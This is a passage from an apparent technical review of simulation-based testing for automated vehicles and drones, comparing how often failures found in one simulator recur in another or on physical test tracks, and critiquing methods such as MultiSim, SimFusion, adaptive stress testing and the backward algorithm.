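| Of these, also violations in the second | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Violations only in the second | 38 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 53% | 94% |

The two simulators agreed on nearly all of the scenarios selected using Pro-SiVIC, but on only about half of those selected using the other simulator. The agreement rate therefore depends on the scenarios as well as the simulators. The reason for the difference is unclear, but a tester who had rerun only Pro-SiVIC's failures would have thought the two simulators were almost interchangeable.

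Differences in movement caused more of the disagreement than differences in detection. Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and pedestrian never came dangerously close. In the other 45, they came close but PeVi detected the pedestrian. All 24 Pro-SiVIC violations that disappeared in PreScan were cases where the two no longer came close. In about 15% of PreScan's scenarios, the closest distance between car and pedestrian differed by at least 4 m between simulators, which is a lot for a straight road with one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues had to convert starting positions, angles and units from one simulator to the other, which could explain some of the difference.

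PreScan and Pro-SiVIC also differed in how they connected to PeVi. PreScan exchanged data with PeVi in step, but PeVi ran too slowly to receive about a fifth of Pro-SiVIC's messages. The researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common measurements. They found that the lost messages then made no difference to the results.

The two sets of failures also suggested different faults. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 violations happened with the car travelling faster than 18.9 m/s. In Pro-SiVIC, most violations involved a pedestrian walking at a certain angle to the road and faster than 1.2 m/s. An engineer with only PreScan would have studied the car's speed, while one with only Pro-SiVIC would have studied the pedestrian's direction. The one clear pattern in both simulators was that every scenario with the car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) or more was a violation. This may be more useful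 than a list of individual matches, because an engineer can look for the cause of a pattern even if the exact scenarios don't cause violations in both.

Borg and colleagues compared the two simulators on the three measures that the search had tried to minimise. The distance from the pedestrian to the warning zone in front of the car was the most consistent, and the time to collision, which came from the simulated sensor, was the least consistent. In almost half of the scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC, the time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in PreScan. Part of this difference is an artefact, because PeVi records a time to collision of 4 seconds whenever the sensor detects no one or the pedestrian stays far away.

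Borg and colleagues recommend guiding searches with measures that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal parts, especially its sensors. This should raise agreement between simulators, but it could also steer the search away from sensor failures, which are among the failures a tester most wants to find in a pedestrian detection system.

### Digital siblings

Biagiola and colleagues combined two general-purpose simulators to predict what would happen in a third. They called the pair **digital siblings**, by analogy with a digital twin, which simulates one specific machine. The siblings were BeamNG and Udacity, and the twin was Donkey's simulation of a one-sixteenth-scale car. The simulated cars had to stay in their lane on a winding road. The researchers tested three neural networks, each trained once on ordinary simulator images and once on images altered to look real, which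 made six cases.

A search generated roads in each sibling, BeamNG and Udacity, and the researchers then ran every road in the other sibling too. They grouped the roads into cells by the number of turns and the sharpness of the curves, and calculated the share of roads in each cell on which the car failed in each simulator. They then multiplied the two siblings' shares to get a combined score. In one cell, with three turns, the car failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the product was zero, and it never failed in Donkey either. In another cell, with a single sharp turn, the car failed on every road in both siblings, so the product was 1, but it failed on half of those roads in Donkey.

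Multiplying the siblings' failure rates treats the failures within a cell as independent. Suppose half of the roads in a cell fail in each sibling. The product is 0.25 whether the same half fails in both, so that the siblings agree on every road, or opposite halves fail, so that they agree on none.

The researchers scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as a tester lowers the threshold for calling a cell dangerous. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing would score between 0.1 and 0.2, because only a small share of the cells contained a failure in Donkey. The siblings together scored higher than either simulator alone in four of the six cases. Averaged over all six, the scores were 0.60 for the pair, 0.58 for BeamNG and 0.50 for Udacity.

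The pair was thus only slightly better than the better sibling alone. Its main value was to protect the tester from relying on the worse simulator. A tester using only Udacity would have done noticeably worse, and without Donkey's results, the tester could not have known in advance which simulator to prefer.

Udacity and Donkey share an engine, but in these results BeamNG's failure rates correlated more strongly with Donkey's than Udacity's did in five of the six cases. This is rough evidence that the engine does not largely determine which roads fail. *Simulator Ensembles* later observed that the car in Udacity cannot steer as sharply as the cars in the other two simulators. This may be one reason for the result, since a setting like this can matter more than a shared engine.

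The results from Udacity and Donkey correlate partly because some roads are truly difficult in any simulator, and partly because the two simulators share mistakes. Their errors therefore can't be assumed to be independent. Separating these two causes would require runs of a physical car.

### Searching for agreement

The digital siblings method compares simulators after the searches have ended, so a search may spend hours on failures that occur in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles* presents MultiSim, which runs each new road in two simulators during the search. It records how far the car strays from the centre of its lane in each, and counts a distance above 2.2 m as a failure. The search favours roads where the car strays far in both simulators and the two distances are similar. A road with distances of 2.5 m and 2.6 m therefore ranks higher than one with 3.0 m and 1.0 m. The search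 also favours roads that differ from earlier ones, so that it doesn't keep testing the same bend.

To check the results, the researchers took up to three failures from each failing cell of roads and ran each one five times in the simulator that the search had not used. They called a failure valid only if it recurred all five times, a strict rule that also rejects real but flaky failures. A failure found by searching in only one simulator had to recur in both of the others. The average share of valid failures was 70% for MultiSim, 65% for digital siblings and 47% for single simulators.

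The comparison with single simulators favors MultiSim, because its failures have already occurred in two simulators before the check begins, rather than one. Suppose 60% of a single simulator's failures recur in a second simulator, and 78% of those recur in a third. The validity is 0.6 × 0.78 = 47%. If the tester first removed the failures that didn't recur in the second simulator, the validity would be 78%, although the search had found the same failures. Digital siblings also apply this filter, so they are the fairer comparison, and MultiSim's validity is five percentage points higher than theirs. MultiSim has a clearer advantage in the number of simulator-agnostic failures, finding up to 3.4 times as many on average.

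The averages also combine results that vary widely by network and simulator pair. When MultiSim searched BeamNG and Donkey and checked the failures in Udacity, 99% were valid for one lane-keeping network and 98% for another, but only about 26% were valid for the third, which also uses a planned path to steer. The highest rate for that network was 80%, when MultiSim searched BeamNG and Udacity and checked the failures in Donkey.

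The high figures may be due as much to Udacity as to the failures themselves. If Udacity's car steers less sharply than the others, it will leave the lane on many demanding roads, so a failure found in another simulator has a good chance of recurring there. The researchers suggest that this explains why Udacity looked reliable as a check but introduced spurious failures when it was used in the search. It would help to know how often the car fails in Udacity on roads that it passes in both BeamNG and Donkey. If it fails on most of them, a recurrence in Udacity adds little evidence.

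Watching individual runs can show why two simulators disagree. With one network, the car in BeamNG sometimes moved into the left lane and stayed there when a stretch of road shorter than 15 m led into a left turn. On the same road in Donkey, the car kept to its lane. The researchers did not trace the cause, which would have required examining the simulators' code.

MultiSim also used a classifier trained to predict disagreement between simulators, and discarded any road for which the predicted chance was above 70%. This doubled the average number of valid failures for the third network, from 4.1 to 8.3 per search, and made little difference for the other two. The filter suits a tester who wants failures that are easy to confirm. But a fault that only one simulator can reproduce will cause disagreement, so the filter would discard the roads that reveal it before any simulator had run them.

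### Predicting which simulator to use

SimFusion, the method of Sorokin and colleagues, also predicts disagreement but uses the prediction in the opposite way. If it predicts that its light and detailed simulators will agree on a scenario, it runs the scenario only in the light one. Otherwise, it runs the scenario in the detailed one, which serves as the reference.

Before the search, Sorokin and colleagues labelled their 592 paired runs "agree" or "disagree". They then trained a classifier to estimate the probability of agreement from the scenario's inputs alone, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian. For the pedestrian crossing, the classifier uses the seven most similar scenarios in the training data. If the simulators agreed on six of them, and each counts equally, the estimate is 6/7, or 86%. This is above the 80% threshold, so the new scenario goes to the light simulator.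 If they agreed on only five, the estimate is 71% and the scenario goes to CARLA.

The search then continues as an ordinary evolutionary search, scoring each scenario with the result from whichever simulator ran it. At the end, the researchers reran the failures from the light simulator in the detailed one and counted only those that recurred. The averages for six searches were:

| | Confirmed failures, detailed simulator only | Confirmed failures, SimFusion | Reduction in detailed runs |
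|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 76 | 247 | 33% |
| Car cutting in | 129 | 177 | 32% |
| Motorway lane change | 16 | 44 | 23% |

Across the three tasks, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search of the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer detailed runs. It also found 1.6 times as many as a search that used a statistical model to skip some simulations. At the crossing, its failures covered 94% of the clusters of similar behaviour, against 60% for the search in CARLA alone, but they were spread much less evenly among them.

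Speed explains little of why SimFusion found more failures than the CARLA search. At the crossing, SimFusion ran only 14% more tests in the same three hours, but 60% of its tests were failures, compared with about 20% for the CARLA search. In the cut-in task, SimFusion found more failures even though it ran slightly fewer tests.

The classifier's predictions also explain only part of the improvement. Sorokin and colleagues tested SimFusion with a random choice of simulator in place of the classifier. With the classifier, it found 17% more failures than the random version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for the motorway planner, FrenetiX. They conclude that the gains come from learning where the detailed simulator is worth using. But if SimFusion's 44 motorway failures are 22% more than the random version found, the random version found about 36, compared with 16 for the detailed simulator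 alone. About 20 of the 28 additional failures would then come from mixing the two simulators at random. It is unclear why this would help so much, since searches of the light simulator alone found very few failures that the detailed one confirmed.

The classifier's F1 scores in training were 0.87 for the crossing, 0.86 for the cut-in and 0.75 for the motorway. These scores are hard to interpret because the simulators often agree, which can make a high score easy to get. If F1 is calculated for detecting agreement, a rule that always predicts "agree" would score 0.88 where the simulators agree on 78.5% of scenarios and 0.77 where they agree on 62.3%. In a small audit during the searches, the classifier's score for the crossing fell to 0.74.

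Collecting training data for the crossing also took 7.4 hours of paired runs, more than twice as long as a search. The researchers spread this time over six searches, which raises the average time per confirmed failure from 44 seconds to 62. With only one search, data collection and searching would take 10.4 hours for about 247 failures, or 152 seconds each. Searching CARLA alone takes about 142 seconds per failure and needs no training. The method therefore starts to save time with the second search, unless the driving software has changed enough to make the old predictions wrong.

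When SimFusion wrongly predicts agreement and the light simulator reports a pass, nobody reruns the scenario and a real failure goes unnoticed. Of the passes the researchers sampled, 20% at the crossing and 16% on the motorway were missed failures. SimFusion ran about 170 scenarios in the light simulator in each search of the crossing, so if the sample was representative, it missed at most 34 failures per search while finding 247. On the motorway it missed at most about ten and found 44. These losses are modest in number, but they occur where SimFusion's classifier is confidently wrong, so they could all come from one kind of fault.

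### What the agreement rate hides

The agreement rates of 78.5% for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX do not fit the precision and recall that Sorokin and colleagues give in a footnote. Precision is 6.5% and recall is 11.3% for Autoware Mini, and they are 9.3% and 25.4% for FrenetiX.

Both simulators reported a failure in 1.7% of scenarios. If precision was 6.5%, then 1.7 / 0.065 = 26.2% failed in the light simulator, and if recall was 11.3%, then 1.7 / 0.113 = 15.0% failed in the detailed one. Subtracting the scenarios that failed in only one simulator gives the agreement rate:

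100 − (26.2 − 1.7) − (15.0 − 1.7) = 62.2%

The precision and recall labelled Autoware Mini imply the rate reported for FrenetiX, and those labelled FrenetiX imply 78.5%, the rate reported for Autoware Mini. The labels are evidently swapped in one of the two places.

Precision and recall may also be swapped in the footnote, which would explain why its figures conflict with the remark that missed failures were much more common than spurious ones. Precision would then be 11.3% and 25.4%. On any of these readings, at most about a quarter of the failures found in either the light or the detailed simulator also occurred in the other.

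The four outcomes show how this is compatible with an agreement rate of 78.5%. Taking the footnote's precision and recall as printed, they are:

| | Detailed simulator passes | Detailed simulator fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Light simulator passes** | 76.8% | 5.0% |
| **Light simulator fails** | 16.5% | 1.7% |

Nearly all of the agreement is in the top left cell, where nothing went wrong in either simulator. A program that answered "pass" to every scenario without simulating anything would agree with the detailed simulator 76.8 + 16.5 = 93.3% of the time, more often than the light simulator does, but it would never find a failure. If precision and recall are swapped in the footnote, the program would still agree on 81.8% of scenarios.

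For the other system, only 6.5% of the light simulator's failures recurred in the detailed simulator, while 18% of the scenarios that passed in the light simulator failed in the detailed one. A tester looking for real failures would have done better to rerun the scenarios that had passed. Exchanging precision and recall changes the two figures to 11% and 29% but not the conclusion.

This goes beyond the problem of shared errors, because the two simulators' failures coincide less often than they would by chance. The choice of scenarios may be partly responsible. The researchers combined random scenarios with ones from searches to get a balanced set of passes and failures. A search in either simulator, light or detailed, collects that simulator's failures, including those caused by its own errors. Pooling scenarios from both searches can therefore make the simulators look more opposed than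 they would on ordinary traffic.

A more informative rate leaves out the scenarios that passed in both simulators. Of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, 7% failed in both for the system with 78.5% agreement, and 4% did for the other system. Both figures hold even if the footnote has swapped precision and recall. For PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, the same calculation gives 29% for scenarios found in PreScan and 90% for those found in Pro-SiVIC, so the rate still depends on where the scenarios came from.

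## When a nearby scenario fails instead

Sorokin and colleagues confirm a failure from their light simulator only if exactly the same inputs also fail in the detailed one. Under this rule, they can dismiss a failure even when almost identical inputs fail in the detailed simulator.

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 11.2 m/s, and its controller ignores pedestrians until they are in the street. A pedestrian runs out at 3 m/s from the kerb, which is 1.9 m from the middle of the car's lane. The car is 1.8 m wide, so the pedestrian must cover 1.9 + 0.9 = 2.8 m to get clear, which takes 0.93 seconds. The car starts braking when the pedestrian leaves the kerb, at 4 m/s² in the light simulator and 6 m/s² in the detailed one. By the time the pedestrian is clear, it could have travelled

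light: 11.2 × 0.93 − ½ × 4 × 0.93² = 8.7 m

detailed: 11.2 × 0.93 − ½ × 6 × 0.93² = 7.8 m

If the car is 8.3 m away when the pedestrian runs out, it hits them in the light simulator and misses them by half a metre in the detailed one. If it is 7.5 m away, it hits them in both. Whether the collision at 8.3 m is spurious depends on what counts as the same failure:

| Standard | What the tester does | Verdict on the collision at 8.3 m |
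|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | Reruns it at 8.3 m in the detailed simulator | Spurious |
| Nearby inputs | Also tries distances up to 1 m shorter or longer | Real, because 7.5 m fails |
| Same fault | Looks for any failure with the same cause | Real, because the controller ignores people on the kerb in both simulators |

The same-inputs standard is the easiest to apply, and it suits a tester who wants to know how often the light simulator's individual verdicts are right. But it is overly strict for failures close to the threshold.

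The nearby-inputs standard needs a limit on how far the tester may look, because a wide enough search will find a failure somewhere. Suppose 5% of scenarios in the detailed simulator fail, scattered at random. A tester who tries 20 neighbours of a spurious failure then has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of finding at least one that fails. To allow for this, the tester can try the same number of neighbours around scenarios that passed in the light simulator and compare how often the two searches find a failure.

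The same-fault standard matters most to an engineer who has to repair the car, but it requires diagnosing what caused each collision. One test is to make the controller monitor the kerb as well and see whether both collisions disappear. The repair has to be specific to the suspected fault, because a car that drives very slowly everywhere would avoid both collisions whatever had caused them.

### Searching for the most likely failure

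Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues used at the crossing, searches for the *most likely* failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues explain that a search can almost always find some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any controller to avoid it. A search for the lowest safety margin may return many such crashes. Lee and colleagues instead searched for likely near-collisions between aircraft, to test prototypes of the ACAS X collision avoidance system.

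The reward adds up the log-probabilities of the disturbances and penalises a run that ends without a failure. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), this penalty grows with the run's final distance from a failure, which guides the search before it has found one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) sets the penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance in metres between car and pedestrian, so a run that ends 2 m short of a collision loses 12,000 and one that ends 5 m short loses 15,000.

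Once the search finds failures, it ranks them by probability. Suppose a pedestrian's acceleration at each step follows a normal distribution. An acceleration k standard deviations from the average lowers the log-probability by k²/2. Ten steps at one standard deviation lower it by 10 × ½ = 5, while a single step at ten standard deviations lowers it by 10²/2 = 50. Both change the pedestrian's speed by the same amount, but the gradual change is e⁴⁵ times as likely.

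The 2019 study replaced the log-probability with −log(1 + M), where M is a disturbance's distance from the average in standard deviations. This reverses the order in the example, because the ten small changes now carry a total penalty of 10 × log 2 = 6.9, while the sudden lurch carries only log 11 = 2.4. The failure with the best score may therefore not be the most likely one under the researchers' own model of pedestrians.

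If a search does find the most likely failure, no other single failure is more likely. The others can still be far more likely in total, because a thousand failures that are each half as likely as the one found would together be 500 times as likely.

A likely failure can also be more useful to an engineer. In one of the 2019 crossings, the pedestrian started 4 m from the middle of the lane and hardly had to change course to be hit. The best failure there scored −1.7. Koren and colleagues blame the car for this collision and suggest extending its sensing beyond the kerb. In another crossing, the pedestrian started 2 m from the middle and had to turn toward the car to be hit, and the best failure scored −62. They blame the pedestrian for that collision and say it doesn't show how to improve the car. They propose counting only collisions the car is responsible for, but this would need a formal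 rule for assigning blame.

### The backward algorithm

Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) use the **backward algorithm** to get from a failure in a low-fidelity simulator to a similar one in a high-fidelity simulator.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, devised the algorithm for a video game in which a player must make many correct moves before scoring. Suppose a task needs 50 correct moves, with two choices each time, and one mistake ends the attempt. A player choosing at random would need about 2⁵⁰ attempts, or a quadrillion. With a recording of a successful attempt, the player can start one move from the end and learn only that move, then start two moves from the end, and so on. The number of steps needed is then on the order of the square of the task's length, here 50² = 2,500. Salimans and Chen moved the start back when at least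 20% of runs matched the recording's score.

For Koren and colleagues, the recording is a failure from the low-fidelity simulator. Their version works as follows:

1. Run adaptive stress testing in the low-fidelity simulator until it finds a collision.
2. Replay the disturbances from that collision in the high-fidelity simulator, which provides a state to start from at each time step.
3. Start ten steps before the end of the replay, when the car and pedestrian are already close, and train a policy to cause a collision from there in the high-fidelity simulator.
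4. When a batch of runs contains a failure, move the start back four steps and train again. If a set number of training rounds brings no failure, move back to the next step anyway.
5. Reject the candidate as spurious after five consecutive moves without a failure. Otherwise, continue towards the beginning of the scenario.

The policy's choices are partly random, so it can depart from the replay. In the example above, the collision at 8.3 m does not recur in the detailed simulator. But if the pedestrian sets off 0.07 seconds later, the car is 0.8 m closer and hits them. The algorithm can find that delay and report a collision, so it applies something close to the nearby-inputs standard.

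### Results at the crossing

Koren and colleagues tried the algorithm on five pairs of simulators and counted simulation steps. They trained the high-fidelity policy either from scratch or, where possible, starting from the policy that had learned in the low-fidelity simulator:

| Low-fidelity simplification | Low-fidelity steps | Direct high-fidelity search | Backward algorithm, from scratch | Backward algorithm, with low-fidelity policy |
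|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| Tracker that smooths measurements switched off | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulated laser perception | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |
| Simple simulator instead of NVIDIA DriveSim | 265,450 | Not reported | 4,060 | Not reported |

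In the four cases that included a direct search, the best version of the algorithm needed 5% to 34% as many high-fidelity steps as that search. The largest reduction was in the perception case, where the simulators differed most. The policy could not carry over in that case because the two networks had different sizes.

This saves computing time only if the low-fidelity steps are fast enough. With the tracker off, the algorithm saved 44,800 − 2,750 = 42,050 high-fidelity steps but ran 112,000 low-fidelity ones, so it saved time only if a low-fidelity step took less than 38% as long as a high-fidelity one. The rounding case did not save time. The limit there is 77%, but rounding numbers does not make a simulation faster, and the two stages together took 60,040 steps, 28% more than the direct search. The case does show that a failure can persist when precision changes.

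The failures found by the backward algorithm also scored better than those from direct searches. In the time-step case, its best score was −745.6, compared with −819.9 for the direct search. If these scores are log-probabilities, as in the study's formula, the better failure is about 10³² times as likely. The direct search therefore found a failure far less likely than the most likely one, and the backward algorithm may have done the same.

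Each example uses only one car and one pedestrian, and the study reports a single result for each method, without repeated runs. Three direct searches of apparently the same high-fidelity simulator took 44,800, 46,800 and 44,800 steps, so the baseline looks fairly stable, but there is no similar check on the backward algorithm. The car also ignores pedestrians outside the street, an obvious flaw that makes failures easier to find in every simulator. It had the same simple controller even in DriveSim.

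Later research offers little further evidence. *ReMAV* (2023) presents another way to find likely failures of automated cars. It describes the backward algorithm but says technical limitations and a lack of standard benchmarks hindered an open comparison.

In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) developed an alternative that can return to the low-fidelity simulator when it reaches unfamiliar situations, and that uses high-fidelity results to correct what it has learned there. They compared it with a search of one simulator, on a four-by-four grid where an adversary tries to intercept a moving target. The low-fidelity version ignores puddles, which often delay both players in the high-fidelity version. Early in the search, the new method found about six times as many failures per high-fidelity sample, but this advantage disappeared as the search continued.

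Beard and Baheri confirm a failure by checking whether each of its steps is possible in the high-fidelity simulator. This is a lenient standard. A player in a puddle has a 20% chance of moving as intended, so a failure that needs three such moves passes the check even though all three succeed only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

### What a rejection means

The backward algorithm rejects a candidate as spurious when it fails to find a similar failure within its budget, even if one exists. Suppose a real failure exists near the candidate, and training has a 20% chance of finding it from each starting point. If the attempts are independent, the algorithm will miss it five times in a row, and wrongly reject the candidate, 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. If the chance is 50%, this falls to 3%. More training at each starting point reduces these errors, but the algorithm then takes longer to reject failures that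 really are spurious.

In several cases outside the five examples, Koren and colleagues saw the algorithm miss real failures when it started with the low-fidelity policy but find them when it trained from scratch. They suggest that the policy had already settled on a narrow range of disturbances and no longer explored enough. They recommend trying the low-fidelity policy first and training from scratch if that fails, so a rejection with the low-fidelity policy should not be final.

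They also expect that rejecting spurious failures will take little computation, because the first runs start near the end and are short. However, all five examples ended in a failure, so they don't show how much computation a rejection takes or how often it is correct. A tester could measure the error rate by giving the algorithm candidates with known high-fidelity failures nearby and counting how many it rejects. Without such a test, "no failure found in 20,000 steps" is a more accurate description than "spurious".

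### Whether the two failures are related

A success can also mislead, because the high-fidelity failure may have little to do with the original one. The policy is rewarded for any likely collision, even one very different from the replay, and it controls more of the run as the starting point moves back. A search that began with a pedestrian running out late could end with one who turns back in the middle of the road.

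In the perception case, the algorithm needed 6,330 steps instead of 135,000, so the replay clearly helped. But it may have helped mainly by starting the search with the car and pedestrian close together. A useful control would start from a low-fidelity run that ended in a near miss. If the algorithm then found a collision just as quickly, the original failure would have contributed little beyond a good starting position.

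Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) found in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* that reusing what a search had learned about one system could help when testing a related system, even when the two systems failed in substantially different ways. If reuse makes a search faster, that is therefore only weak evidence that the two systems' failures have the same cause.

An engineer looking for a failure to investigate can use any collision the algorithm finds in the high-fidelity simulator. Before using that collision to judge how reliable the low-fidelity simulator is, a tester should compare the pedestrian's path in the low- and high-fidelity collisions and check whether the same repair prevents both.

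### Adjusting the simulator during the search

Another approach is to change the low-fidelity simulator so that its failures recur more often in the high-fidelity one. In *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, Baheri and Kochenderfer do this with an inner loop that searches over scenarios and an outer loop that searches over simulator settings such as the time step. The outer loop minimises the total difference between low- and high-fidelity runs across a sample of driving tasks.

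Their analysis assumes that margins change smoothly. If e is a scenario and f₁ and f₂ are two settings, one of their theorems states that

|ρ(e; f₁) − ρ(e; f₂)| ≤ C × ‖f₁ − f₂‖

for some constant C. In other words, a small change in the settings can change the margin only slightly. Suppose C is 1 m per second of time step. Going from steps of 0.5 seconds to 0.1 seconds can then change a margin by at most 0.4 m. A failure with a margin of −0.6 m must recur with exactly the same inputs, because its new margin is −0.2 m or lower. A failure with a margin of −0.3 m might disappear.

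This guarantee would be valuable, but testers do not usually know C. The margin may also jump if the controller brakes suddenly when a pedestrian enters the street. The proof relies on an earlier theorem about changing the scenario while the settings stay fixed. That theorem does not cover changes to the settings, so the inequality is another assumption.

Baheri and Kochenderfer also estimate how many runs the method needs. For this they assume strong convexity, which means that the margin has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl. A car with two separate faults is likely to have two low points. The total number of runs is

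samples per iteration × inner iterations × outer iterations

If the margin changes by at most 1 m per unit of input, their formula requires 738 samples to estimate the margin to within 0.1 m with 95% confidence. With 100 inner and 20 outer iterations, the search would need about 1.5 million runs, which would take more than 500 days at 30 seconds each. Searches often need far fewer samples in practice than such worst-case bounds, but this bound is no reason to expect that here.

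Their last theorem concerns an outer loop that uses Bayesian optimisation. The total shortfall from the best settings grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds. This bound concerns how closely the settings match the high-fidelity simulator on the sampled tasks, so settings that match well in ordinary driving may still give the wrong verdict near a collision.

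Baheri and Kochenderfer leave experiments to future work. The multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation of Shahrooei and colleagues has been tested, but it chooses among fixed simulators and does not adjust their settings. Sorokin and colleagues describe a more recent method, MFBO-Drive (2026), which chooses each scenario and its fidelity level together. They say that it reduces computation while maintaining test quality.

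## From the simulator to the physical system

In most of the comparisons so far, the reference system was another simulator. To learn whether a failure would happen in reality, testers have to recreate the scenario with a physical machine, which they usually do for only a few scenarios. The most useful studies recreate scenarios that passed in simulation as well as ones that failed, which can reveal failures the simulator missed.

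### Comparing verdicts scenario by scenario

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, recreated a simulated pedestrian-crossing scenario on a test track in California. A full-size Lincoln running Baidu's Apollo driving software turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started across the road, hesitated, then walked on. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy along the same path. The scenario had three inputs: how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so a run can fail without a collision.

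They simulated 1,294 scenarios, of which 2% failed, and chose seven for the track. They ran each of these between two and five times:

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Track runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Passed, with inputs close to those of failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, with only passes nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Two scenarios that had failed in simulation also failed in five of their eight track runs (62.5%), and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Each scenario failed in some track runs and passed in others, so a tester who had run each only once could have reported a reliability percentage of 0%, 50% or 100%.

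The missed failure came from a scenario that had looked safe in simulation, where the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian, the second largest distance of the seven. In one track run, the car came within 1.94 m. In the other two runs, the distances were 6.36 m and 5.73 m, close to the simulated figure. Some of this variation arose because someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

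These results don't give the recall for all 1,294 scenarios. If one in 15 of the simulated passes would fail on the track, the simulator would have missed about 85 real failures and found about 16, among its 26 simulated failures, for a recall of 16%. But ten of the 15 runs used scenarios close to failures, so one in 15 is probably too high for simulated passes in general.

Fremont and colleagues also replayed the track recordings to look for the causes of the failures. They attribute the collision to detection software that lost the pedestrian for at least a second, and another failure to a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four failures, the planner made unsafe decisions, typically switching between yielding and going ahead. They did not compare these causes with those of the simulated failures, so the five recurrences meet the same-inputs standard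 but may not meet the same-fault standard.

A small car allows many more tests. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three lane-keeping networks on a one-sixteenth-scale Donkey car, both on an 11 m indoor track and in a simulator that copied the car, its camera and the track. All three networks drove normal laps without failing. To provoke failures, the researchers altered the camera images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. They drove one lap in the simulator and one on the track for each of the 285 combinations of network, corruption and strength. A lap failed if the car left the road, even if it recovered.

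They report that nearly 60% of the results carried over from simulation to reality. This understates how often the verdicts agreed, because they counted a match only if both laps had the same severity score. The score depends on whether the car recovered and on which of five sectors it was in when it left the road, so two failed laps could count as a mismatch. Their other figures allow a rough reconstruction of the verdicts:

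| | Physical car passes | Physical car fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated car passes** | 61 | 25 |
| **Simulated car fails** | 18 | 181 |

Of the 199 simulated failures, 181 recurred on the physical car, a precision of 91%. The physical car failed 206 times in total, so recall was 88%. These counts are approximate because the paper gives the number of simulated passes as 86 in one place and 88 in another. Both precision and recall are far higher than in the comparisons between simulators, but many of the corrupted images were too poor to drive with in either the simulator or the real world. The physical car failed in 72% of the settings, so picking settings at random would have given a precision of 72%. It also failed in 29% of the settings that passed in simulation.

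Stocco and colleagues got a different result with adversarial attacks, which add a pattern to every camera image to push the steering to one side. Of 36 such settings, 32 failed in simulation, and 22 of those (69%) also failed on the track. Eight of the ten failures that occurred only in simulation came from one network, which never failed under attack on the track. They suggest that noise in real images disrupts the attack. They conclude that testers can study these attacks reliably in simulation alone, because no attack did more harm on the track than in simulation. But only four settings passed in simulation, so this is weak evidence that simulation reveals every failure that would occur on the track.

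Disagreements between the simulated and physical results can also have causes other than the simulator. The researchers trained separate networks for the simulated and physical cars, each on images from its own environment, so a spurious failure may reflect a weakness that only the simulated car's network had. With one lap per setting, some disagreements may be due to flakiness. The oracle could also make mistakes, because the physical car has no position sensor and another neural network estimated its position from the camera images, with an average error of 2.3 cm on a road 52 cm wide.

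Some failures depend more on software than on physics. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes 11,160 simulated tests of Drone Response, a system that controls search-and-rescue drones. The researchers sent commands at awkward moments, sometimes adding disturbances such as GPS noise. They reduced the 77 failed tests to 11 distinct cases, three of which were mistakes in the oracle. In one of the real faults, the drone ignored a switch to a mode that gives the pilot control during take-off. This happened in all 20 runs when the command came within a second, in 65% of runs when it came after one to five seconds, and never when it came later.

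The researchers then tried to reproduce six of the simulated failures with a physical six-rotor drone, and four recurred. The two that did not both involved geofences, the virtual boundaries that a drone must not cross. Failures caused by a command arriving before the software is ready for it have a good chance of recurring, because they depend little on how well the simulator models the air. The researchers tested only failures they had already found in the simulator, so the flights can't be used to estimate how many failures it missed.

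Apart from the small car's laps, these percentages come from very few runs. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 31% to 86% for the Lincoln's five out of eight, and 30% to 90% for the drone's four out of six. The Lincoln's interval is too narrow as a guide to other failures, because its eight runs covered only two scenarios.

### Comparing paths and averages

Other studies compare simulated and physical behaviour without checking whether individual failures recur. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) replicates a study by Haq and colleagues that compared a network's steering errors on real and simulated images. Haq and colleagues paired real and simulated drives if the network steered similarly in both, even if the scenes looked different. For the replication, Stocco and colleagues recorded 31 drives with the small car and used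 CycleGAN, a neural network that converts images from one style to another, to turn each real image into one that looked simulated.

The networks' average steering errors on the real and converted images differed by 0.01 to 0.06, on a scale where 1 is full steering to one side. With the original matching method, they differed by 0.06 to 0.08. The improvement was clearest for a network called Autumn, which had a statistically large difference in errors on 30 of 31 drives with the original method and on none with the converted images.

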